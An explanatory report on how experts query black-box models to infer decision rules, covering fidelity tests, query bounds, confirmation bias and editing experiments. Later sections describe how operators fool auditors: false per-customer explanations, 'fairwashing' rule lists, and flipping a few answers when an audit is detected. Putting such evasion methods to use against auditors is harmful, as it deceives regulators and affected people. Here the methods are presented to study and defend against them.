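# How experts question a model to work out how it decides, and how reliable the answer is

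## What it means to question a model about its decisions

Questioning a model means giving it cases and working out from its answers how it decides. A model here is a computer program that has learned from examples to turn an input (a scan, a loan application, a paragraph of text) into an output such as a diagnosis or a decision. Many current models consist of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can find the rule a model follows just by reading them. So people who need to know how a model decides, such as doctors, auditors, scientists and the engineers who built it, often experiment by changing something in a case and seeing whether the output changes.

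In this report, the decision rule is the relation between inputs and outputs that the questioned model actually follows. The questioner is the person, or in some experiments the language model, who tries to discover that rule. A query is one input together with the output that the questioned model returns for it. An inferred account is the questioner's conclusion about what the decision rule is, which may be right or wrong.

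The work runs in a loop of five steps.

1. Put a query to the model.
2. Read the answer.
3. Form a hypothesis about the decision rule.
4. Choose a next query that could refute the hypothesis.
5. Check the finished account on cases that played no part in building it.

The questioner repeats the first four steps for as long as time and money allow. Choosing each query based on earlier answers is called adaptive querying; the alternative is to use a fixed or random set of cases. The fifth step needs new cases because an account will naturally fit the answers the questioner used to build it.

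### A loan model with ten fields

Suppose a bank has a model that takes ten yes/no fields about an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". The fields record whether the applicant has a steady job, owns a home, has savings, missed a payment in the past year, has other debts, has a guarantor, has a degree, lives in a city, is under thirty, and applied online. Ten yes/no fields allow 2^10 = 1,024 possible applicants. The questioner starts with four of these applicants, varying only the first four fields and leaving the other six at "no".

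| Query | Steady job | Owns home | Savings | Missed payment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | refuse |

Two hypotheses fit all four answers. The first is that the model approves applicants who have a steady job, have savings and missed no payment. The second replaces the steady job with home ownership. The table cannot show which is right, because every applicant in it had both a steady job and a home, or neither. Asking the model about a hundred more applicants like these would not help.

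An applicant with a steady job, savings and a clean payment record but no home helps distinguish the two rules. The steady-job rule predicts "approve" and the home-ownership rule predicts "refuse". The model returns "approve", so the home-ownership rule is wrong.

The steady-job rule fits the answers so far, but it is not proven. A model that accepts either a steady job or a home would also have approved this applicant, and to rule that out the questioner needs to test a homeowner without a steady job. Rules that involve the six untouched fields also remain possible, and how far a limited number of queries can narrow down the possible rules is a separate problem. The discussion below assumes that the steady-job rule is the true one.

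### Access, scope and kinds of explanation

The questioner in this example has black-box access, which covers only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal computations. For a rule this short, that would be enough to work out how the model decides. For models that learn from data it often isn't, even when they are tiny, so people who can see every number inside a model may still have to question it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, showed 1,000 people the complete arithmetic of small models. Participants first worked out the output for one input, then said what the output would be after a small change to that input, without room to redo the calculation. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would succeed half the time. Among the 930 people who passed an attention check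 and reported a full effort, 77% got the changed case right for a decision tree, which is a flow chart of simple comparisons. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. For one with a single hidden layer of three nodes, 54% got the changed case right, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

Accounts also differ in how many decisions they explain. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) separates local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, knowing the patterns a model follows in general. Its example of local interpretability is a rejected loan. "The bank turned her down over a missed payment" is a local account. Even if it is correct, her neighbour may not be able to use it to predict the outcome of his own application. The steady-job rule is a global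 account because it gives an output for all 1,024 applicants.

A local account is often an attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The crudest way to get one is to flip each field in turn and record how the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, generates many variants of a single case, collects the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the scores. Flipping one field at a time can miss fields that matter. For example, the loan model rejects an applicant who has a steady job but no savings and a missed payment. Changing only her savings or only her missed payment doesn't alter the decision, because either problem is enough for rejection. Every field therefore scores zero, even though her lack of savings and missed payment caused the rejection.

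This case is better handled with a counterfactual input, a version of the original changed just enough to alter the output. For this applicant, it is the same file with savings added and the missed payment also removed.

Some of the features a questioner finds are bad reasons for a decision. Suppose another bank at first offered online applications only to customers with good records. Online applicants nearly always repaid, so a model trained on those loans might approve people partly because they applied online. Applying online would then be a shortcut feature, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. It would stop working once the bank let everyone apply online.

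The last distinction is between faithful and merely plausible explanations in words. A faithful explanation names what the output really depended on, while a merely plausible one only sounds reasonable. "Insufficient job stability" is a plausible explanation for any refusal, but it is false for an applicant with a steady job and a missed payment. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two patients whose profiles differ only in age. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. They infer from such cases that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases, a principle that experimenters can use.

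### Testing an account

The simulation test is based on that principle. Someone uses an inferred account of how the model decides to predict its outputs on cases they haven't seen. Fidelity is the share of those predictions that are correct.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two simulation tasks for human subjects. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an explanation, an input and the model's output, and says how to change the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the second task so that people predict the output for an input that the experimenters have already edited. This version is easier to score and to run with many participants.

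A fidelity score means little on its own. In the loan example, the refuted home-ownership rule and the model's actual rule both require savings and a clean payment record, so they can disagree only about the 256 applicants who have both. Of those, they disagree about the 128 who have a job or own a home, but not both. The home-ownership rule therefore predicts 896 of the 1,024 possible outputs correctly, a fidelity of 87.5%, even though it is the wrong account of how the model decides.

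The model refuses 896 of the 1,024 applicants, so somebody who knows nothing about it can also score 87.5% by saying "refuse" every time. That score doesn't by itself show a good grasp of the model.

Experts can correct for this by comparing fidelity with the score from always guessing the more common output, or by choosing test cases on which that guess does badly. If approvals and refusals are equal in number, always guessing "refuse" scores 50%. The home-ownership rule correctly predicts half of the approvals and about 93% of the refusals, so it scores roughly 71% overall. That score more fairly reflects an account that has two of its three conditions right.

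Experts in particular can also predict a model's outputs well without understanding the model, because they often know the right answers themselves. If a diagnostic model is right 90% of the time, a doctor who ignores it and diagnoses every patient correctly will match its output 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of cases that the model had got right and got wrong. They also kept the explained cases apart from the test cases, since some explanations give the output away, and they measured each person's accuracy twice. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new ones, then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted again. The difference between the two scores measures what the explanations added. The study tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data, film reviews and income records. Of the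 ten combinations, only LIME on the income records gave a statistically significant gain, of about 11 percentage points. Average accuracy on those records was already about 71% before any explanation. Without the first measurement, most of the methods would have looked as if they worked. The groups were small (32 undergraduates in all), so the study could easily have missed modest benefits from the other methods.

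Even a test balanced in this way needs that first measurement. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of the human participants. They included equal numbers of cases that the tested model got right and wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanations or examples of the tested model's behaviour. To reach 0.7, they must have matched at least 40% of the tested model's mistakes. The most likely reason, which Poché and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that the language models were solving the task themselves and making similar mistakes.

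Mayne and colleagues build the comparison into the score. They take a predictor's accuracy with the explanation and without it, and compute

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A value of 1 means that the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means that it added nothing, and a negative value means that it made prediction worse. Because the score divides the gain in accuracy by the distance to a perfect score, a gain of 7.5 points counts for more when accuracy is already high. Going from 87.5% to 95% closes 60% of that distance, while going from 50% to 57.5% closes 15%.

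All of these scores depend on which unseen cases are in the test. Suppose 96 in 100 of the bank's real applicants have either both a steady job and a home or neither. On a random sample of them, the home-ownership rule will reach a fidelity of about 96% or better, even though the model never uses the home field. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity on ordinary cases while naming the wrong feature, and only applicants who have a job or a home but not both will expose the error. Test cases too far from the explained one have a different problem, because the model's answer may depend on information the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a model explains, by comparing weights, that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The observer must then predict whether the model will call a pea as heavy as a dollar bill, which depends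 on the weight the model assigns to the bill, and the explanation doesn't include that. In their own experiments, the test cases differ from the original in at most two features.

### From printed rules to open-ended questions

People were questioning programs about their decisions well before these tests existed, and the early systems could give faithful explanations with almost no extra work. Expert systems of the 1970s worked from rules that specialists had dictated and programmers had typed in. The best-known, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging command, RULE, which displayed the rule the program was working on. By 1975 this had grown into two commands for users, WHY and HOW.

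*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session with MYCIN. The program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists three facts it has already established, and prints the rule that connects them to the question. If the physician types WHY again, the program explains why it needs the category. HOW shows where an established fact came from. For one such fact, the reply is that the physician had supplied it in answer to question 11. The program drew these explanations from a record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, with the reason for each failure. The answers were faithful because they translated the rules the program had used.

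MYCIN's explanations could still be poor. The project's members found that the program contained no information about why its rules held, did not track the conversation, and often misinterpreted users' questions, since a simple question could mean four or five different things.

A neural network has no such rules to print. Any explanation short enough to follow leaves out most of the computation, and the user cannot tell whether the omitted part mattered. By the late 2010s computer scientists were proposing conversation as a way to address this problem. They argued that a single explanation might hide something, so users should be able to keep asking questions until they are satisfied, such as why the model gave one output rather than another, which training examples influenced it, and what is the smallest change that would reverse it. In one imagined exchange, a program correctly labels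 a photograph as a fish, but the explanation makes the user suspect that the program relied on the background. She looks at similar training images, erases the background and submits the picture again. This is the same loop as in the loan example, except that the user can also draw hypotheses from the explanations.

A user can be satisfied with an incorrect account, so satisfaction is an unreliable rule for when to stop asking questions. When Hase and Bansal had people rate explanations, the ratings did not appear to predict which ones helped them foresee the model's outputs. If home ownership was the first idea to occur to the questioner with four answers, she has a simple rule that makes sense for a bank and is consistent with all four answers. She could reasonably stop there, satisfied, and be wrong about one possible applicant in eight.

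## How much a limited number of questions can reveal

In the loan example, a fifth query was enough to reject the home-ownership rule because the questioner was comparing only two rules. With more candidates she needs more queries, and counting the possible answers gives a minimum number. Each answer is yes or no, so k queries can produce at most 2^k different sequences of answers. She can't tell apart two rules that give the same sequence, so to single out one of N rules she needs 2^k to be at least N, or k to be at least log2(N). Adaptive querying doesn't lower this minimum, since there are still at most 2^k sequences.

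Suppose a model approves an applicant exactly when two particular fields have particular values, such as when the applicant has savings and no missed payment. Ten yes-or-no fields make 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 180 possible rules. Seven approve-or-reject answers can distinguish at most 2^7 = 128 rules, so the questioner needs at least eight to distinguish all 180.

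Eight questions are still too few. Any applicant has exactly one combination of values in each pair of fields, so it satisfies only 45 of the 180 rules. If the model refuses the first applicant, 135 rules remain, which is more than seven further answers can separate. Eight would be enough only if every answer removed about half of the remaining rules, and this refusal removes only a quarter. An approval leaves only 45 rules, and the questioner can then change the approved applicant's fields one at a time. The two changes that lead to a refusal identify the two fields in the rule, and nine changes are always enough because the tenth result follows from the others.

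The number of queries needed depends heavily on which rules the questioner is willing to consider. The steady-job rule has three conditions, so it isn't among the 180. There are 120 × 8 = 960 rules of its form, and she needs at least ten queries to tell them apart. If she assumes nothing about the rule's form, she has to allow for every combination of approvals and refusals across the 1,024 applicants. That makes 2^1024 possible rules, and she has to ask about every applicant. Any general account she reaches with fewer queries depends partly on an assumption.

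### Asking about a case and asking about a rule

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, distinguished several kinds of question a learner might ask about an unknown rule. In a membership query, the learner presents one case and asks how the rule classifies it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole rule and receives either a "yes" or a counterexample, which is a case the proposed rule gets wrong. One of her examples is a learner who doesn't know which poker hands beat which. This learner could use a membership query to ask about two particular hands, or an equivalence query to propose that a hand wins whenever it has two or three cards of equal value. The reply to that proposal might be a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

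Equivalence queries can be very efficient. In one strategy that Angluin describes, the learner proposes the remaining candidates' majority prediction for each case, so any counterexample removes at least half of them. Only 45 of the 180 loan rules approve any given applicant, so the first proposal would be "refuse everyone". The counterexample would be an applicant the model approves, which is what the questioner most needs.

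A human questioner can usually make only membership queries. The loan model returns an output for an applicant, but it can't confirm or correct a proposed rule. Only someone who already knew the model's decision rule could do that reliably. Researchers who have planted a rule in a model know it, but a doctor or an outside auditor rarely has such a person to ask.

A questioner may need far more queries than the counting minimum. Suppose the model approves exactly one of 1,024 possible applicants. The minimum is ten queries, but each refusal rules out only one candidate rule, so the questioner may need 1,023. Angluin proved that equivalence queries don't help either in such a case if the questioner may propose only candidate rules. The number of candidate rules therefore predicts the number of queries poorly, and *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight other measures that researchers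 have used instead.

Her practical substitute for an equivalence query, the final check in the questioning loop, is to test the proposed rule on randomly drawn cases. If the rule is wrong on more than a share ε of cases, it passes q such tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q.

### Behaviour that rarely shows

The same calculation gives the chance of missing something unusual. Suppose a model behaves oddly on a share q of its inputs, and the questioner draws k inputs independently at random. Each draw misses the behaviour with probability 1 − q, so all k miss it with probability (1 − q)^k. If q is 1%, 100 queries miss the behaviour 37% of the time, and the questioner needs 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If q is 0.1%, she needs 2,995. If she sees nothing odd in 100 queries, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the behaviour affects less than about 3% of inputs.

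The formula assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs the model will receive in use. It also assumes that the questioner recognises the behaviour when she sees it, which is hard because an improper refusal looks just like a proper one. A questioner with a good suspicion may need far fewer questions than the formula gives. If she suspects that the model favours online applicants, she can change that one field and compare the outputs. But the formula still applies to behaviour that nobody has thought of.

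Averages are easier to learn. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models and used other neural networks as auditors to estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. With auditing networks of 10,000 parameters or more, going from 4 to 100 queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the models' internal computations typically cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this access helps less because the outputs already contain the averages, so the main limit is the number of queries. However, many different rules produce the same gap, so knowing the gap is not enough to identify the rule.

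### Rules that no query can separate

Sometimes more queries don't help at all. Suppose another loan model multiplies monthly income by a weight w1 and annual income by a weight w2, then approves applicants if the sum is above 40,000. Annual income is 12 times monthly income, so the sum is (w1 + 12·w2) × monthly income. A model that uses only the monthly figure, with a weight of 12, therefore makes the same decisions as one that uses only the annual figure, with a weight of 1. The questioner could tell them apart by entering figures that don't match, such as a monthly income of 2,000 and an annual income of 60,000, which the first model refuses and the second approves. But if the bank's software calculates one figure from the other, she can't enter such a pair, and no number of queries will show her how the model weights the two figures.

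Suppose that all of one hospital's scans come from the same machine and carry the same printed label. A questioner who has only those scans can't tell whether a model relies on the label or on the machine's image quality. This matters little as long as the two occur together. But at a second hospital with the same machine and a different label, whether the model works could depend on which one it uses.

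The other source of ambiguity is inputs the questioner never tries. Suppose she asks the original loan model about all 16 combinations of the first four fields and leaves the other six at "no". She knows its decisions on those 16 applicants but has no direct evidence about the other 1,008. A model that follows the steady-job rule but also approves everyone with a guarantor would have given the same 16 answers. Random queries across all ten fields would limit the share of applicants her account can be wrong about. They wouldn't show where the remaining errors are, and those errors could all fall on one kind of applicant.

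In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) give a test for whether queries can settle a question about a model in principle. They call a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must either both have it or both lack it. For example, it is testable whether changing one feature ever changes a model's decision, but not whether the developers deleted somebody's records from the training data, because two models with different training histories could have identical outputs.

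### Whether explanations save queries

If an operator returns an explanation with each output, an auditor might need fewer queries. Yadav and colleagues worked out how many fewer for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as sex. The auditor looks for a responsive pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different outputs. If more than a share ε of all pairs are responsive, the auditor must detect the sensitivity with probability at least 1 − δ. If none are, the auditor must never report sensitivity. The auditor knows the type of model, and the operator answers truthfully.

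| What the auditor receives | Type of model | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for random pairs | any | on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs |
| Nearest counterfactual input | linear | 1 |
| Anchor | linear | on the order of d log(2c/ε), for d features and a constant c |
| Path through the tree | decision tree | on the order of the number of nodes |

The bound for random pairs is the rare-behaviour formula again. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, it takes 299 pairs.

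The one-query result follows from the geometry of a linear model, which gives each feature a weight and approves when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. A flat boundary therefore separates approvals from refusals. The shortest path from any input to that boundary runs at right angles to it, and following that path changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the nearest counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, that feature has zero weight.

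This depends on the explanation being the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance. Many people would find a counterfactual more useful if it changed as few features as possible, but it might then change only the feature with the largest weight and leave out others the model uses. The auditor must also know that the model is linear. For a neural network, one counterfactual describes the decision boundary only near one input.

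An anchor explains a model's output with a rule that gives a range for each feature within which the output always, or nearly always, stays the same. An example is "Anyone with an income above 50,000 and no missed payments gets approved." In the worst case, an auditor needs about as many queries to learn a linear model with anchors as with no explanations, because an anchor can be true but cover only inputs whose outputs the auditor could already have deduced. Typical anchors help more than this: on a standard set of income records, Yadav and colleagues used them to learn a linear model more accurately, with fewer than half the queries they needed without anchors.

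For decision trees, the explanation is the sequence of comparisons that led to the output. The number of queries needed in the worst case grows with the size of the tree, but the average is much lower. On a tree of 1,158 nodes trained on the income records, the auditor needed an average of 10 queries to find that the model used sex, against 160 for random testing. On a tree of 1,030 nodes trained on credit records, the averages were 54 and 905. The gain was small on a third dataset, where random testing needed only 9 to 17 queries. These averages cover only features that the tree uses. Showing that a tree never uses a feature can require exploring the whole tree.

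### Explanations designed to mislead

An operator who is breaking the law has a reason to lie. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such an operator to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes. The paper divides a model's inputs into legitimate features and features that the operator doesn't want to admit using. A customer sends one input and gets back a decision and an explanation. She can check that the explanation describes her own case and fits the decision, but she can't see whether the same reason leads to the same decision for others.

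Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a customer can't detect a lie from a single explanation of a decision. The operator can make the real decision using forbidden features, then build a second model that uses only legitimate features and gives this customer the same decision, and explain that model instead. Such a model always exists because it has to match only one decision. Half of all possible yes/no models on the legitimate features give that decision.

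Comparing two decisions can expose a false explanation. Suppose a club refuses people who are 60 or over and in disguise, but tells a disguised 62-year-old that the disguise was the reason. If the club admits a disguised 49-year-old, the explanation was false. Le Merrer and Trédan call these two customers an incoherent pair, meaning two inputs that have the same legitimate features but get different decisions. They show that every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, so an exhaustive search will find one.

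Finding such a case by chance takes longer. In one study, researchers trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as forbidden features. Replacing all four of a person's values with another person's changed the decision in 4.25% of cases on average, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. By the rare-behaviour formula, a tester would need 107 pairs for a 99% chance of finding a changed decision when replacing all four values, and about 1,700 when replacing only sex and marital status. The paper's own counts, 160 and 2,555, are higher than its average rates imply. These are a lot of pairs for one customer to test but very few for a regulator, unless the operator limits queries.

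The test can miss a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race but does not use race itself. Such a model produces no incoherent pairs, so it counts as legitimate unless the tester puts postcodes on the forbidden list.

The bouncer invents a new reason for each customer. A company can also offer one false account of its whole model, and Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to produce one automatically. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions and the company has to explain them. The company searches for a short list of if-then rules that agrees with the model on most of the group's cases but treats men and women, or black and white people, more equally than the model does. It presents this list as the explanation. The search minimises

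(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

where unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and β and λ set how much unfairness and length count.

On the income records, the real model had an unfairness of 0.13. The chosen rule list had 0.058 and matched the model's output on 90.8% of the group's cases. On records of criminal reoffending, the model had an unfairness of 0.17 and the list 0.080, but the list matched the model on only 74.8% of cases. The method also worked for individuals. Aïvodji and colleagues took every woman in the income data whom the model had rejected and whose nearest neighbours it had treated unequally. For each of them, they found a rule list that also rejected her but had no measured unfairness among those neighbours.

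The attack works because a company whose account may be wrong on one case in ten can choose which cases those are. Testing a tailored account on people outside the complaining group is unlikely to expose the company. The original experiments found a slight drop in fidelity for such people, but Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested four datasets and several types of model and found comparable fidelity on new people, and even on other models. They suggest finding the range of unfairness among all simple accounts with high fidelity. If the range is wide, the company's choice of a fair-looking one proves little.

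Both attacks falsify the explanations but don't change the model's decisions, so an auditor who can query the real model can ignore the explanations, compare approval rates between groups, and search for incoherent pairs. Checking the explanations may take more samples. Yadav and colleagues show that verifying an anchor's claimed accuracy to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. At 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, their formula gives about 18,400 samples. By comparison, 299 random pairs would detect sensitivity on 1% of pairs without any explanations.

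An explanation can be true but misleading. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income. That may be true, but it isn't the counterfactual she would need to challenge the decision.

### Answers changed for the audit

The decisions themselves may be false if the operator knows who is asking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. According to the report, Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made its advertising look cleaner than it was.

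An operator may need to change very few answers to bring a model within the permitted limit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 cases, half from each of two groups, and the gap in approval rates is 0.01 above that limit. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the operator needs to change only two.

The auditor can plant cases whose true answers are already known, for example because someone posing as an ordinary customer submitted them earlier. If the operator changes m of n answers, and a planted case goes unrecognised with probability u, then k planted cases expose the manipulation with probability 1 − (1 − um/n)^k. If the operator changes two of 400 answers and u is 0.8, fifty planted cases expose the manipulation only about 18% of the time.

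Godinot and colleagues propose making the operator commit to answers for a much larger set of cases. The auditor then reads some of those answers through a cryptographic method that hides which ones it reads, so the operator has to falsify answers across the whole set to pass reliably. In their simulations, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very small on a dataset where one group made up only 8% of cases.

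Another defence, proposed in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), is to compare the audit answers with a second source of information about the model, even an unreliable one. On income records, this had an 80% detection rate when answers were flipped at random, but only 57% when they were manipulated by shifting the model's scores. Outside information matters because a false yes/no answer looks the same as a true one. Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks to spot answers that really belonged to a different input. Given only one query and its yes/no answer, the networks did no better than chance, even after training on up to 1,400 queries to each of about 1,050 models. Access to the audited model's internal computations improved detection. An auditor might still catch an operator by comparing many answers from the same model, but only if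 the answers conflict with each other or with something the auditor already knows. Yadav and colleagues conclude that no auditor can use queries to detect an operator who answers every one from a different, well-behaved model. They suggest that the operator hand the real model to a trusted third party, who then answers the auditor's queries.

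## How people choose their questions

A questioner who chooses her queries badly may need far more than the minimum. In the best-known experiment on how people choose queries, participants make up cases and are told whether each one fits a hidden rule. Questioning a model has the same structure.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers and a reason for each, and Wason said whether the set fitted. Wason asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

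Suppose a student thinks the rule is "numbers going up by two", when the real rule is "numbers in increasing order". She tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and gets a yes both times. Every set that fits her rule will get a yes, because numbers going up by two are also in increasing order. To find her mistake, she has to try a set that breaks her rule and still gets a yes, such as 2, 4, 7. Trying 6, 4, 2 wouldn't help, because both rules predict a no.

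Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average before announcing, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Wason also compared each set with the reasons the student had given so far. The six tried an average of 1.79 conflicting sets for every set that agreed with their reasons. The 22 averaged 0.24, and 15 of them tried no conflicting sets.

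Students tended to keep their first idea. For 18 of the 22, the rule they announced included their reason for choosing their first set. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, more than half of their next sets still fitted that rule, and three students later announced the same rule again in different words.

### When a positive test finds the error

Wason's result became a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a habit that often works well. Someone with this habit, which they named the positive test strategy, queries cases that she expects to fit her hypothesis. A negative test is a query about a case she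 expects not to fit.

Whether positive tests can expose a wrong hypothesis depends on how it overlaps with the true rule. The student who believes in "numbers going up by two" could be in any of these situations:

| True rule | Positive test that exposes the error | Negative test that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | none exists | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
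| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | none exists |

Wason deliberately chose a rule that puts most people in the top row, where their hypothesis is too narrow. If the hypothesis were instead too broad, as in the bottom row, a student who tried only negative tests would never find her mistake.

The same thing happens with the loan model, which approves applicants who have a steady job, savings and no missed payments. Suppose the questioner wrongly believes that applicants also need to own a home. The model approves all 64 applicants who fit her rule, so no positive test can expose the error. If she instead leaves out the job condition and believes that savings and no missed payments are enough, 256 applicants fit her rule and the model refuses half of them, so a positive test has an even chance of exposing the error.

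The home-ownership rule from the original example is neither too narrow nor too broad. It approves 128 applicants, as the model does, but 64 of them are the wrong people. A random positive test therefore exposes it with probability 64/128, or 50%. The rule also refuses 896 applicants, 64 of whom the model approves, so a random negative test exposes it with probability 64/896, or about 7%. Klayman and Ha show that this advantage is general. If the hypothesis and the true rule each pick out a share p of all cases, then

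chance that a positive test exposes the error = (1 − p)/p × chance that a negative test does.

Here p is 1/8, so positive tests are seven times as good. For a model that flags one scan in a hundred, they would be 99 times as good. Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly investigate fairly rare things, such as a disease, and that their hypotheses are usually about the right size. Under those conditions the strategy is sensible. But the questioner usually can't tell whether her hypothesis is too narrow, and if it is, she will get one yes after another and become more confident.

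She can easily check her account against applicants the model has already approved. Half of the 128 possible approvals don't own a home, so if she wrongly believes that a home is necessary, each approved file she checks has a 50% chance of revealing the mistake. With random negative tests, the chance would be 64 in 960, or less than 7%. Klayman and Ha count this check as a positive test too, because it starts from cases known to have the property of interest.

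Keeping two hypotheses in mind also helps. The applicant with a steady job but no home, whose case settled the original example, is a positive test of the steady-job rule and a negative test of the home-ownership rule. A questioner considering only the home-ownership rule would have had little reason to ask about him. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version of Wason's task in which the experimenters labelled sets of increasing numbers "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of answering yes or no. Participants tried even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they did much better. They treated MED as a second rule to discover, and positive tests of one rule could expose errors in the other.

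### Tools for changing an input

Software for examining models lets people query them quickly and often gives more than a yes or no. Prospector, a 2016 research tool, was designed for data scientists, and its developers tried it with a team predicting diabetes from medical records. A user can pick one patient, change a value such as blood sugar, and see how the predicted risk changes. The user can also ask how a feature affects predictions in general, and Prospector plots, for each value of that feature, what the average prediction would be if every patient had that value.

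Google's What-If Tool, released in 2018, also lets users edit a case and run the model again with little or no programming. They can ask which existing case with a different output is most similar to this one, whether the model makes more mistakes for one group of people than another, and how two models differ on the same data.

The user still has to decide what to change, and an average can mislead her. For example, a curve averaged over all loan applicants wouldn't show that savings make no difference to the model's decision about someone who has missed a payment.

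### Editing hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested how much people learn about a model when they can edit its inputs freely. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get only about 60% of such reviews right, while the two models scored 88% and 90%. Participants therefore couldn't predict the models well from their own judgment of the reviews, whereas experts often know the right answer and can use it to predict a model.

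The simpler model was linear, with a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural network for text. The 173 participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, each worked with one of the two models for about 90 minutes.

For each review, participants first guessed whether the model had classified it as genuine or fake. They then saw the model's answer and its confidence, and had three minutes to edit the review so that the confidence fell or the answer flipped. The screen updated after each edit. They could reword the review or cut irrelevant details, such as changing "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't change its account of the stay. There were 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Participants averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output on roughly 225 different texts.

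The seven groups, of about 25 people each, differed in the explanations they saw during training. Nobody saw explanations during the tests. For each model, a control group edited without explanations. A group with the linear model saw words highlighted according to their actual weights. Two groups with BERT saw local explanations, which highlighted the words that mattered most in the review on the screen. One group's highlights came from LIME and the other's from integrated gradients, which uses the model's internal computations to score each word.

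The last two groups saw explanations of BERT's general behaviour. The researchers produced these by training a linear model to copy BERT's answers on about 13,700 other reviews. The linear model matched BERT on 88% of those reviews. Both groups saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights, and one group also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each answer.

| Model | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Drop in confidence, test reviews | Answers flipped, test reviews |
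|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear | its word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT | none | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| BERT | weights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT | the same weights and a word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

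Guessing at random would give about 50%, so everyone was only slightly better than chance at predicting the models. No explanation made a statistically significant difference, even for the linear model, whose highlights showed exactly how it worked. The groups were small, though, and the results for the linear model are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of nearly 7. Every group could edit, so the experiment can't show how much people learned from editing.

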